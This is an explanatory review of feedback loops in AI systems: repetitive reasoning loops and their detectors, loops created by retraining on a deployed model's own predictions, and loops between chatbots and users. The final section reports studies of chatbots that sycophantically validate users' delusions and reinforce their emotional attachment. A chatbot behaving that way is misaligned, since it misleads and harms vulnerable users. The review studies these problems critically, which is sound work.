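Because circling in meaning comes before verbatim repetition, a detector can try to catch a statement loop before it forms. The one in *Circular Reasoning* gives each sentence a score based on the model's internal state:

x(i) = w · h(i) + b

Here h(i) is the average internal state over sentence i, written as a list of numbers. The weights w and the constant b come from a simple classifier trained to separate looping text from normal text, which it does with more than 99% accuracy. A positive score means the sentence resembles looping text.

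A single high score means little, because healthy reasoning also includes moments of doubt. The detector therefore keeps a cumulative sum of how far the scores exceed a reference value r, the average score in healthy runs:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r)

Scores above r raise the sum S and scores below r lower it, but never below zero, so a long run of low scores can't offset later high ones. The detector raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

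In this invented example, r is −1, the threshold is 4, and the alarm requires three sentences in a row:

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Sum S | Sentences in a row above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
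| 9 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 3: alarm |

A rule that reacted to any positive score would have raised a false alarm at sentence 3, where the model wrote that a step might be wrong and then continued. From sentence 6 on, the scores stay above the healthy average, and the sum climbs until it triggers the alarm at sentence 10.

Across eight open models, the detector caught 64–76% of statement loops before verbatim repetition began. On average, it caught them 37 to 51 sentences ahead, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms in 24–34% of healthy runs. When it didn't require several sentences in a row, it caught 72–86% of loops but raised false alarms in 40–62% of healthy runs.

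These false alarm rates are surprisingly high given that the researchers set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum in 50 healthy runs. A new run of the same kind has at most a 1-in-51 chance of exceeding even that highest sum, so the false alarm rate should be below 2%. The healthy runs in the test may have differed from the first 50, for instance by being longer. Because r is the healthy average, nothing steadily pulls the sum back towards zero, and it tends to drift upwards in a long run. A higher r, such as the midpoint between the healthy and looping averages, would reduce this drift but delay detection.

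### What an alarm is worth

The paper describes its results as "High Predictability with Low False Alarms". For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the detector caught 74% of loops, with 24% false alarms. Whether 24% is low depends on how many runs loop. This model had statement loops in 6–7% of its runs on two ordinary benchmarks. At a similar rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 runs would loop and 950 would not.

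- Of the 50 looping runs, the detector catches 0.74 × 50 = 37.
- Of the 950 healthy runs, it flags 0.24 × 950 = 228.
- The share of correct alarms is 37 / (37 + 228), or about 14%.

Six out of seven alarms are therefore wrong. The problem doesn't show in the paper's own test because about half of the runs looped, and at that proportion about 76% of alarms are correct. If 1% of runs loop, 3% of alarms are correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the alarms to be correct when 5% of runs loop.

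A detector like this could still be useful if the response to an alarm does little harm. The researchers responded by inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." When they waited for three verbatim repetitions before inserting it, the same DeepSeek model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of statement loops, compared with 88% when they used early detection. Of the 50 loops in the example, acting early would rescue about four more, but it would also cut short 228 healthy runs. A run that finishes may also still give a wrong answer. It makes more sense to treat the early alarm as a reason to watch the run more closely, and to intervene only once the text repeats.

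### Editing the model's stored context

Telling a model to conclude leaves the repeated sentences in its context. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes them from the context. A model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it processes, and attention uses them later. This store, the KV cache, keeps every copy of a repeated sentence available to attention.

LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens for three signs:

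- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text can be compressed to less than 12% of its length.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 90% for at least six tokens in a row.

If at least two signs are present and the repetition persists, LoopGuard cuts the cache to at most 1,024 tokens. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text, and a sample of the recent text without the repeated blocks. The words already written stay in the output, but the model can no longer attend to most of them. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text.

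Xu and colleagues tested this on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, using a different benchmark also called LoopBench. LoopGuard reduced the share of runs that looped from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%, and the average output from about 2,500 tokens, the maximum, to about 1,400. A version that pruned the cache constantly still left 79.8% of runs looping. These results are good evidence for the attention account, because looping nearly stops when LoopGuard cuts the return path.

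The measured benefit is probably overstated. Runs shorter than 2,480 tokens can't count as loops, so they count as successes whatever they contain. Two-fifths of the prompts also instruct the model to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly, so stopping isn't clearly the right response.

LoopGuard intervened about 4.8 times per run. Xu and colleagues argue that this takes little computing time, though they report no timings. Losing information is probably the bigger problem. The prompts average 3,853 tokens in one half of the benchmark and 5,376 in the other, so a typical first intervention removes more than three-quarters of what the model has stored. A model that has lost the figures in a problem may stop repeating itself but still give a wrong answer. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored 53.6, against 50.5 with the full cache. But the answers in such tests are usually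 a few words long, and LoopGuard never acts in the first 64 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of repeated cuts.

A gentler approach adjusts attention without deleting anything. When a classifier predicts trouble, Zhang and colleagues' method shifts attention back towards the pattern of healthy runs. Across five models, the average loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, while accuracy on normal questions rose slightly. For Qwen3.6-27B, the loop rate fell only from 28.8% to 26.4%.

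### More randomness, or a growing penalty

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. If each token in a 20-token sentence has one serious rival, the Llama model's odds of 400 to 1 in favour of continuing give it about a 5% chance of leaving the loop in each repetition at temperature 1. At 0.6, a common default, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. With the Gemma model's odds of 60 million to 1, the chance would be negligible at either temperature. Raising the temperature therefore works best early in a loop, before the odds have climbed.

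Raising the temperature works much better on statement loops than on number loops. In *Circular Reasoning*, raising it from 0.1 to 1 (and allowing more candidate tokens) cut statement loops in the DeepSeek model from 61% to 4%, but number loops only from 31% to 15%. The same change increased number loops in Phi-4-reasoning from 20% to 39%.

More random sampling also affects text that isn't looping. Chen and Wang asked Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as lists and tables. At temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, none of 360 runs looped to the length limit, compared with 54 at the default settings. But the model produced only 47% of the requested items on average, down from 66%. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because the model still hasn't learned the step it was missing. In their puzzle, a model at temperature 1 escaped its loops but took 2.7 times as many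 steps as a perfect learner.

LoopGuard has the advantage that it intervenes only once a run starts looping. However, Xu and colleagues tested it only with the model always choosing the most likely token, when loops are most common, so nobody knows how much it would help at temperature 1. It also requires access to the cache, which customers of a hosted model don't have. For statement loops, raising the temperature is the easier first step.

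Penalising repetition directly is another option, but a crude penalty can cause new errors. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a standard repetition penalty to 1.30, a Gemma 4 model writing Rust code began to avoid the correct command `writeln!` because it had already appeared, and produced the nonexistent `writable!` instead.

Chen and Wang propose a penalty that starts only after the same 24 tokens have led to the same next token twice. It starts at 0.8 and triples with each further occurrence. This makes it a balancing loop that grows faster than the model's confidence. By the fifth step it reaches 64.8, which exceeds the strongest preference for repeating that they measured. In 1,800 runs on five models, the penalty reduced the number of loops that reached the length limit from 319 to 1, and it did not lower accuracy in mathematics on the two models tested for this. However, it made models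 worse at copying text when asked to. For verbatim loops, the evidence for this penalty is better than the evidence for LoopGuard because it includes a realistic baseline and a check on correct answers.

These remedies can stop a loop, but they don't supply a fact or idea that the model lacks. Lazaridis and colleagues reduced loops in the Gemma 4 models from 46 to 12 of 384 runs by editing a small number of internal components. When they let the two larger models write more, however, many failures turned into what they call doom looping, in which the model endlessly corrects itself in new words. LoopGuard and the growing penalty both respond to repeated tokens, so they would miss much of this, though a limit on the length of the reasoning would still end it.

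## Loops through predictions and retraining

A loop through predictions passes through the outside world, so a length limit can't end it the way it can end a reasoning loop, which runs entirely inside one program. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default on a loan. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the repayments harder to afford, and the applicant defaults. The bank records a correct prediction and later trains its next model on that record.

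Performativity is the effect of a published prediction on the outcomes or data that the predictor later encounters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts two medical examples. The first loop is reinforcing: if a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The second is balancing: if a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. The balancing loop can still cause trouble when a new model is trained on these patients. That model would learn that they are rarely readmitted, the hospital might stop the follow-up care, and readmissions would rise again.

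Accuracy is a poor guide in both cases. The first model looks accurate because it helps to cause the deaths it predicts, and the second looks inaccurate because it is useful. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) analyses systems that train partly on their own earlier predictions. It derives two extremes. In one, the model's errors spread without limit. In the other, which the paper associates with users who follow the predictions closely, the errors shrink towards zero. Steadily improving accuracy can therefore be a symptom of a loop.

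### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops into five types by what the decision changes. It checks the types against 27 papers on automated decisions.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part later | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it, so it hears even fewer such accents |
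| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | What happens to the person | A high interest rate causes a default |
| Machine learning model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns only about the skills of the people it hired |

Some of these loops also have an adversarial version, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. A student applying to college might change only a measurement, by practising for the admission test without becoming better prepared, or might become better prepared by studying harder. Several types of loop can occur together, and lending can involve all five. An individual loop can also occur in a conversation, if a chatbot's replies change what its user believes.

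Pagan and colleagues simulated a sampling loop on a platform with 1,000 users from two groups of almost equal size, one less interested in the recommended item than the other. Users who received no recommendation left. The probability that a newcomer came from a given group equaled that group's current share of users, since people tend to attract others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed near that level. The recommender never used group membership as an input, so checking its inputs would not have revealed the problem.

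The classification is most useful for choosing a remedy. An employer that lacks training data on low-ranked candidates can get it by hiring a few of them at random. But if a bank's interest rate causes borrowers to default, changing the training data won't prevent the defaults, so the bank has to change its lending decisions.

### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked what happens if a company deploys a model, collects the data that result, retrains on those data alone and deploys again. They proved that the successive models settle on a single one if

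ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: how far their distribution moves, at most, when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. It limits how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data or the parameters.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss: how sharply it curves upwards around the best parameters. A large γ means that the data hold the parameters firmly in place.

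Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the condition requires it to be below 1. If ε is too large to meet the condition, the system is not guaranteed to settle, though it still may.

In the simplest version of the loan example, the model has one parameter, the default rate it predicts for everyone. With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose 5% of borrowers would default if the bank charged nothing extra for risk, and each percentage point of predicted default adds half a point to actual default. Then ε is 0.5. A first model that predicts 5% leads to a default rate of 7.5%. The second predicts 7.5% and leads to 8.75%, the third leads to about 9.4%, and the default rate eventually settles at 10%.

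The final model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts a 10% default rate and 10% of borrowers default. But half of these defaults happen only because of the loop, and more retraining will never reveal that. If each point of predicted default added 0.9 points to the actual rate, that rate would settle at 50%. The condition guarantees stability, but the loop can still cause a great deal of harm.

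An alternative is to minimise what Perdomo and colleagues call performative risk, the model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces. Predicting 0% for everyone has a lower performative risk than the settled model, because only 5% would then default and the average squared error would be 0.05 instead of 0.09. Minimising this risk can be dangerous, though, because a model can also reduce its error by making bad outcomes more certain.

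The condition is hard to apply directly because the loss of a large neural network is generally not strongly convex, and nobody knows ε before deployment. A company that wants to know its loop gain therefore has to measure it.

### Measuring the loop with noise

Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's isn't enough to detect a feedback loop. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine that scores results for how "newsy" they are, using a classifier that has learned that news attracts clicks. If the search engine features results with high scores, they attract more clicks, which raises their scores further. But a genuine news story would score high on both days without any loop. Switching off the classifier would show whether there is a loop, but other software may depend on it.

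Their solution is to add a small random number to each prediction before publishing it, and to check whether that number affects the next prediction. Let y₁ be today's prediction for one case, ν the noise added to it, and y₂ the next prediction for the same case. If every unit published raises the next prediction by b, then

y₂ = a + b(y₁ + ν) = (a + b·y₁) + b·ν

Here a is what the next prediction would have been if the system had published nothing. It differs from case to case, and nobody can observe it. That doesn't matter, because a computer drew ν at random, so ν is unrelated to both a and y₁. Only the last term connects y₂ with ν, which gives Cov(y₂, ν) = b·Var(ν), and therefore

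b = Cov(y₂, ν) / Var(ν)

The slope of an ordinary regression of the next prediction on today's noise is the loop gain over one period. The experimenter can estimate it without a theory about which path the feedback takes.

The noise has to be small so that users don't suffer, and this limits the precision. The standard error of b is approximately

s / (σ·√n)

where s is the natural spread of the next predictions, σ is the spread of the noise, and n is the number of cases. With s = 1 and σ = 0.05, 10,000 cases give a standard error of 1/(0.05 × 100) = 0.2. A million cases give 1/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.02. With 10,000 cases, a gain of 0.9, which dies out, is only one standard error away from a gain of 1.1, which grows. With a million, the two are ten standard errors apart.

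Part of the natural spread is predictable, and removing that part reduces the number of cases the test needs. A page with a high score today will probably have a high score tomorrow, so Wager and colleagues first estimate the next prediction from today's and analyse only the remainder. If today's prediction explains 91% of the variance, s falls from 1 to 0.3, and 10,000 cases give a standard error of 0.06. Doubling the added noise would halve the standard error but make the results somewhat worse for users.

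Real feedback often changes abruptly as the prediction rises. If the search engine features every result above a certain score, the noise matters mainly for results close to that score. Wager and colleagues therefore extend the regression to curves with jumps, although the experimenter has to specify where a jump might be. The test also treats each case separately, so the slope will not capture clicks that a featured result takes from its neighbours, or effects that take longer than one period to appear.

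Their pilot used a classifier from a working search engine, which was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. The researchers took about 100,000 records from old logs, trained the classifier on half of them, and added artificial feedback to the other half, so the pilot did not measure live feedback. The artificial feedback came from half a dozen rules that raised a feature of a case after a high prediction. Over five simulated periods, the researchers also added noise with a spread of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% prediction by about 2.5 percentage points.

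The estimated curve had roughly the same shape as the inserted feedback, even though the feedback rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The method detected the feedback although its average size was well within the classifier's usual noise. The pilot is good evidence that the test can recover a known loop from realistic data, but it couldn't show whether the test finds unknown loops in a running system.

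### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

The noise test needs a working model, but *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that an organisation can run before it trains one. This test checks for outcome performativity, where a prediction changes the outcome of the case it concerns.

The experimenter assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and uses a chi-squared test to check whether they differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. The assignment must be random because a competent loan officer gives the "risky" label to applicants who are already more likely to default, so they would default more often even if the label had no effect.

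For the simplest case, Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of cases needed in each group:

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

Here p₀ is the share of cases with the outcome after a prediction of 0, p₁ is the share after a prediction of 1, and 3.841 is the threshold that limits false alarms to 5%. Each group needs about 190 cases if the shares are 50% and 60%, but about 19,200 if they are 50% and 51%. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the available cases.

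The formula underestimates the group size an experiment needs. It gives the size at which an average result just reaches the threshold, so about half of experiments that size would miss a real effect. Detecting the effect four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases, or about 390 per group in the first example.

Most of the evidence for the test comes from simulations in which Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial effects to six public datasets. For a real example, they used data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of its page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position made a significant difference to clicks for men's clothing (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87).

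The effect for men's clothing was tiny, and the test detected it in 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. For women's clothing, the detection rate never exceeded 5%, which suggests few false alarms. But the women's data served as the no-effect case only because the same test had found no effect in them. A position on a web page also isn't really a prediction, so this example shows how the statistics behave with rare clicks and weak effects but gives little evidence about deployed predictors.

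A negative result can also mislead. If a high-risk label makes half of the applicants more likely to default and the other half less likely, the two effects can cancel out in the averages. Outcomes such as loan defaults may also take years to appear. In medicine, it would be unethical to decide randomly which patients receive palliative care. A hospital could randomize only borderline cases in which its doctors would accept either decision, but it would then learn only about those cases.

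A positive result doesn't prove that there is a feedback loop, because the changed outcomes must also enter a later model's training data. For example, a bank that never retrains its model on data from its own loans can cause defaults without creating a feedback loop.

### Correcting what the system chose to observe

Many systems get outcome data only for the cases they act on. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) discusses public agencies in this position. A tax office finds out how much someone underreported only by auditing them, and a city learns about a restaurant's food safety violations only by inspecting it. If inspectors go only where a model predicts problems, the problems it missed never enter its training data. Random exploration, which means sending some inspectors to places chosen by chance, provides these missing cases. An agency needs enough random inspections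 to discover new problems without wasting too many inspections.

Testing a model's predictions on rejected applicants can cost little. Suppose a bank rejects 10,000 applicants a quarter because its model expects 30% of them to default. It approves 200 of them at random, and 30 default. That is 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the model's estimate is clearly wrong. By accepting 30 extra defaults, the bank has learned that it was turning away thousands of reasonable customers.

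*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) examines a system that learns from the incidents its own patrols discover. The model is an urn containing one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day, a random draw determines which district the police patrol, and any incident they discover there adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a patrol discovers an incident on 60% of days in district A and 50% of days in district B, and that 80% of the balls currently belong to A. The police then record an average of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 incidents a day in A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 in B. District A therefore supplies 83% of new records, more than its current 80%, so its share keeps rising towards 100%. The difference in discovery rates would justify a share of only about 55%. If the two rates were equal, early luck would determine the final shares.

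The remedy is to give less weight to incidents from places that the police were likely to visit. The usual method divides each incident by the probability that a patrol would be there to see it. An incident in A then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and one in B as 1/0.2 = 5. The daily additions then average 0.6 and 0.5, matching the rates at which patrols find incidents in the two districts. Ensign and colleagues achieved the same effect by discarding some incidents from heavily patrolled districts. They also found that, without such a correction, incidents reported by residents weaken the runaway loop but do not remove it.

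This correction depends on exploration. If the police never visit a district, there are no incidents to reweight. If they visit on 1% of days, each incident counts as 100 and the estimates become erratic. The correction also deals only with what the system observes, so if patrols change how much crime occurs, the adjusted records will still reflect that influence.

### Keeping original data

Retraining only on new data lets errors build up, especially if the data come from earlier models. The resulting decline is known as model collapse. Suppose a model only estimates an average from 100 measurements with a spread of 10, so its typical error is 10/√100 = 1. Each later model learns from 100 values generated by the model before it. Each generation adds a new random error of the same typical size, so after 100 generations the typical error is √100 = 10.

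If each model instead learns from all the data so far, including the original measurements, each new batch has less influence than the one before. The second generation adds an error of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, so the typical error never exceeds √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 1.28.

Accumulating data is less effective against a reinforcing loop. If the gain is 1.2 and the model trains only on new data, a disturbance grows about 9,000-fold in 50 rounds. If the company keeps all its data and every batch is the same size, the disturbance only roughly doubles in that time, but it keeps growing. A fixed share of original data can stop the growth. If a quarter of every training set is data the model can't influence, the gain falls below 1, to 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

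However, original data go out of date. Loan records from before the first model may reflect a different economy, and a bank that relies on them will make other mistakes. The randomly approved loans are a better anchor because they are recent and the model didn't choose them, but they would need enough weight in training to make up the fixed share.

### Pausing retraining and freezing rankings

An organisation can also interrupt the loop automatically when too much of the data comes from the model. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes doing this for medical records. In one of Stummer's examples from Germany, a doctor sees a patient with borderline blood pressure and enters the code for hypertension, because it is the closest one available and justifies the visit for billing. A model trained on such records overestimates how common hypertension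 is. If the model then suggests the code and doctors accept it, the records used to train the next model will contain even more hypertension diagnoses.

The brake first tags every record that contains a suggestion from the AI system. The tag includes the model version, the model's confidence in the suggestion and any change the doctor made. It then tracks the proportion of tagged records in each new model's training data. If the proportion exceeds a threshold, the brake pauses automatic retraining while people check whether the system is amplifying errors or doctors are accepting good advice.

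Stummer suggests an initial threshold of 15%, to be adjusted with experience. No experiment supports the figure, and Stummer knows of no working system that uses this brake. The proportion of tagged records also differs from the loop gain. If 15% of records contain a suggestion, and each adds the model's full error to the distortion already present, the gain is 0.15 and the distortion ends up about 18% larger than it would be without the loop. Suggestions that exaggerate the model's error could do more damage at the same proportion, while a popular tool that is nearly always right might pass 15% within weeks without doing any damage.

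Pausing retraining stops the model from changing, but the current model still influences new records, so the proportion of tagged records can keep rising and waiting won't bring it down. Dropping the tagged records would allow retraining to continue, but the remaining records would overrepresent cases where the doctor ignored a suggestion or never received one. Tagging may be worthwhile even without the pause, because nobody can audit the loop if accepted suggestions look like the doctor's own entries.

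Rankings need a faster brake, especially if AI agents click on results much more quickly than people do. An anonymous and undated disclosure, *Recommendation Circuit Breaker System for Agent-Speed Feedback Loop Stability*, describes one. It monitors how fast items move up and down, whether they swing back and forth, and whether a few items get most of the exposure. A combined score then selects a response:

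- adjusting the weight given to diversity;
- limiting how fast an item can move;
- freezing the ranking at a stored stable version;
- falling back on popularity over a longer period.

The system may also try to tell agents from people and give less weight to clicks from agents while the ranking is unstable.

This published design has no test results, so its false alarm rate is unknown. A sudden news event would also move items quickly, and freezing the ranking would then hide what people are looking for. The last fallback, long-term popularity, is less independent than it seems because it partly reflects what earlier rankings promoted. The graduated responses are still sensible, since limiting how fast an item can move does less harm than a freeze if the alarm is false.

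### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to address such loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that outputs which may be biased affect the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that only high-risk systems have to meet Article 15 and that their providers are responsible for compliance. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or if it poses a significant risk in an area listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The bank's lending model would probably qualify because Annex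 III covers credit assessment, but a shop's recommender probably would not.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The date for Annex III systems was previously 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

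The article sets no test, no acceptable loop gain and no maximum share of AI-influenced data. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and their late preparation was one reason for the postponement. It is also unclear whether a model that its provider retrains every three months "continues to learn" or is a series of new products. A hiring model that never changes can still discourage some groups from applying. The clause on feedback loops would not cover that model, but Article 15's more general duty of resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people might cover it.

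Responsibility can also fall on a company that sees only part of the loop. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, consider a provider that builds a hiring system on another company's language model. The provider is responsible for the system's compliance but may lack the technical information it needs from the other company. It could tag the system's recommendations and track whom employers hire, but might not be able to find out whether text shaped by those recommendations had entered the language model's next training set.

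## Loops between a chatbot and its user

A chatbot and its user can form a loop without retraining, because each responds to what the other has said. Suppose a man suspects that two colleagues are plotting against him. He tells a chatbot, which replies that his instincts are probably right and lists ways in which colleagues undermine people. The next day he returns to the conversation, more convinced, with a new observation that fits the list. The model's input now includes his first message, its own agreement and his stronger claim, which makes it more likely to reply as if the plot were real. If the service has stored a note such as "user is being targeted at work", the belief also carries over into new conversations.

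*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the loop between a chatbot and its user to the psychiatric condition in which two people share and strengthen the same delusion. The paper attributes the chatbot's tendency to agree to training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Users contribute to the loop partly through confirmation bias, the preference for information that supports what they already believe.

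A chatbot and its user form a loop only if the user's conviction changes the chatbot's reply and the reply changes the user's later conviction. A chatbot that calls every poem brilliant may please or mislead its users, but this flattery alone doesn't create a loop because it doesn't depend on what they believe. Let a be the amount by which one extra point of conviction raises the chatbot's endorsement, and b the amount by which one extra point of endorsement raises the user's conviction. Each extra point of conviction then adds a × b points to the user's later conviction. This product is zero if either effect is missing.

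In an invented example, the man's suspicion would fade by a fifth between messages if he were left alone. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.3, the suspicion keeps 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95 of its strength each turn, so the chatbot slows the decline without preventing it. Suppose that each reply also carries over 0.4 of the previous reply's endorsement, because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has written. The loop gain rises to about 1.04, and the suspicion doubles roughly every 16 turns. The conversation history can therefore turn a fading belief into a growing one even if the chatbot's direct response to the user stays the same.

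### Evidence for one half of the loop

Much of the evidence covers only one of the two effects. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm and records the chatbot as validating delusions in almost half of them. But the reports are brief and were written afterwards, so they can't establish whether the chatbot's agreement strengthened the delusions.

An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines the other effect, that of the AI on the user. Participants tried to discover the rule behind sets of numbers. When the AI offered examples that fitted their own guesses, they found the rule less often and became more confident. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes related work by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies made people less willing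 to repair a conflict and more trusting of the chatbot.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed a companion chatbot for four weeks. The chatbot's way of responding drifted, but users' states of vulnerability didn't shift detectably. This doesn't rule out a loop, because users may still have disclosed more within each state.

### A loop through faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a small bias from people to an AI system and back to people. Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the arrays were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65.3% of new arrays as "more sad".

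Fifty new participants then did the task with this classifier. They judged each array, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, were "more sad" 49.9% of the time at baseline, 56.3% on average during the interaction and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The bias had grown from about 3 points in the first group to about 11 points in the second group's last block.

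The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When labels carry little information, a classifier can easily improve its accuracy by favouring the more common one. A classifier trained on correct labels with a 3-point bias added reproduced that bias, while one trained on random labels with the same bias output "more sad" every time.

When people took the classifier's place, the bias didn't grow. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the influence can also be useful. But participants in that task thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the measured influence was equal. This suggests that users won't reliably notice such a loop.

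The experiment is good evidence that bias can pass from people to a classifier and back to people, but it differs from a chatbot conversation in two ways. The classifier stayed fixed while people used it, and the people it influenced were not the ones who had trained it. Nobody trained a new classifier on the second group's answers, so it is unknown whether another round would have amplified the bias further.

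### Mutual change in conversations

Simulations can show both sides changing within one conversation. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a chatbot and another play a user with some degree of paranoia, in 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. Each side's paranoia drove the other's. No person took part, so the result is better evidence about how the model adapts than about human minds.

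*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally can become confident of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The effect persists if the chatbot never makes a false claim, presumably because it can still select true facts that suit the user. It also persists if the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so a warning label is unlikely to be enough.

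*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real users. The researchers obtained 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model marked 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes further ones more likely, from both the user and the chatbot, by an amount that fades with each turn. The model fitted the data clearly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, as one would expect if the chatbot was doing more than echoing the user.

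A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but half of that effect faded in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. On average, its own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. Much of the reinforcement therefore comes from the model's own text, as in a reasoning loop.

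Of these studies, only this one estimates influence in both directions among real chatbot users, but it can't prove cause. For example, when a conversation turns to AI consciousness, the user and the chatbot may both write delusional messages without either persuading the other. The labelling model also read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Most of these users had come forward because they felt harmed, so the results don't show how common such loops are.

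*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined essentially the same logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. That pattern fits a loop, but it would also appear if the most attached users talked for longer anyway.

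### Testing for the loop

A test for these loops needs many turns, a user who escalates, and a comparison conversation in which the same user doesn't. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026) includes all three. The benchmark measures whether chatbots encourage parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond with something that can't return it. A language model plays one of four people, such as a recently widowed retiree, and begins with an ordinary request. Over up to 12 turns, the simulated user treats the chatbot as increasingly human, grows attached to it, depends on it for decisions, or does all three. Two language models, one of which also plays the user, score every reply on seven signals, from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment.

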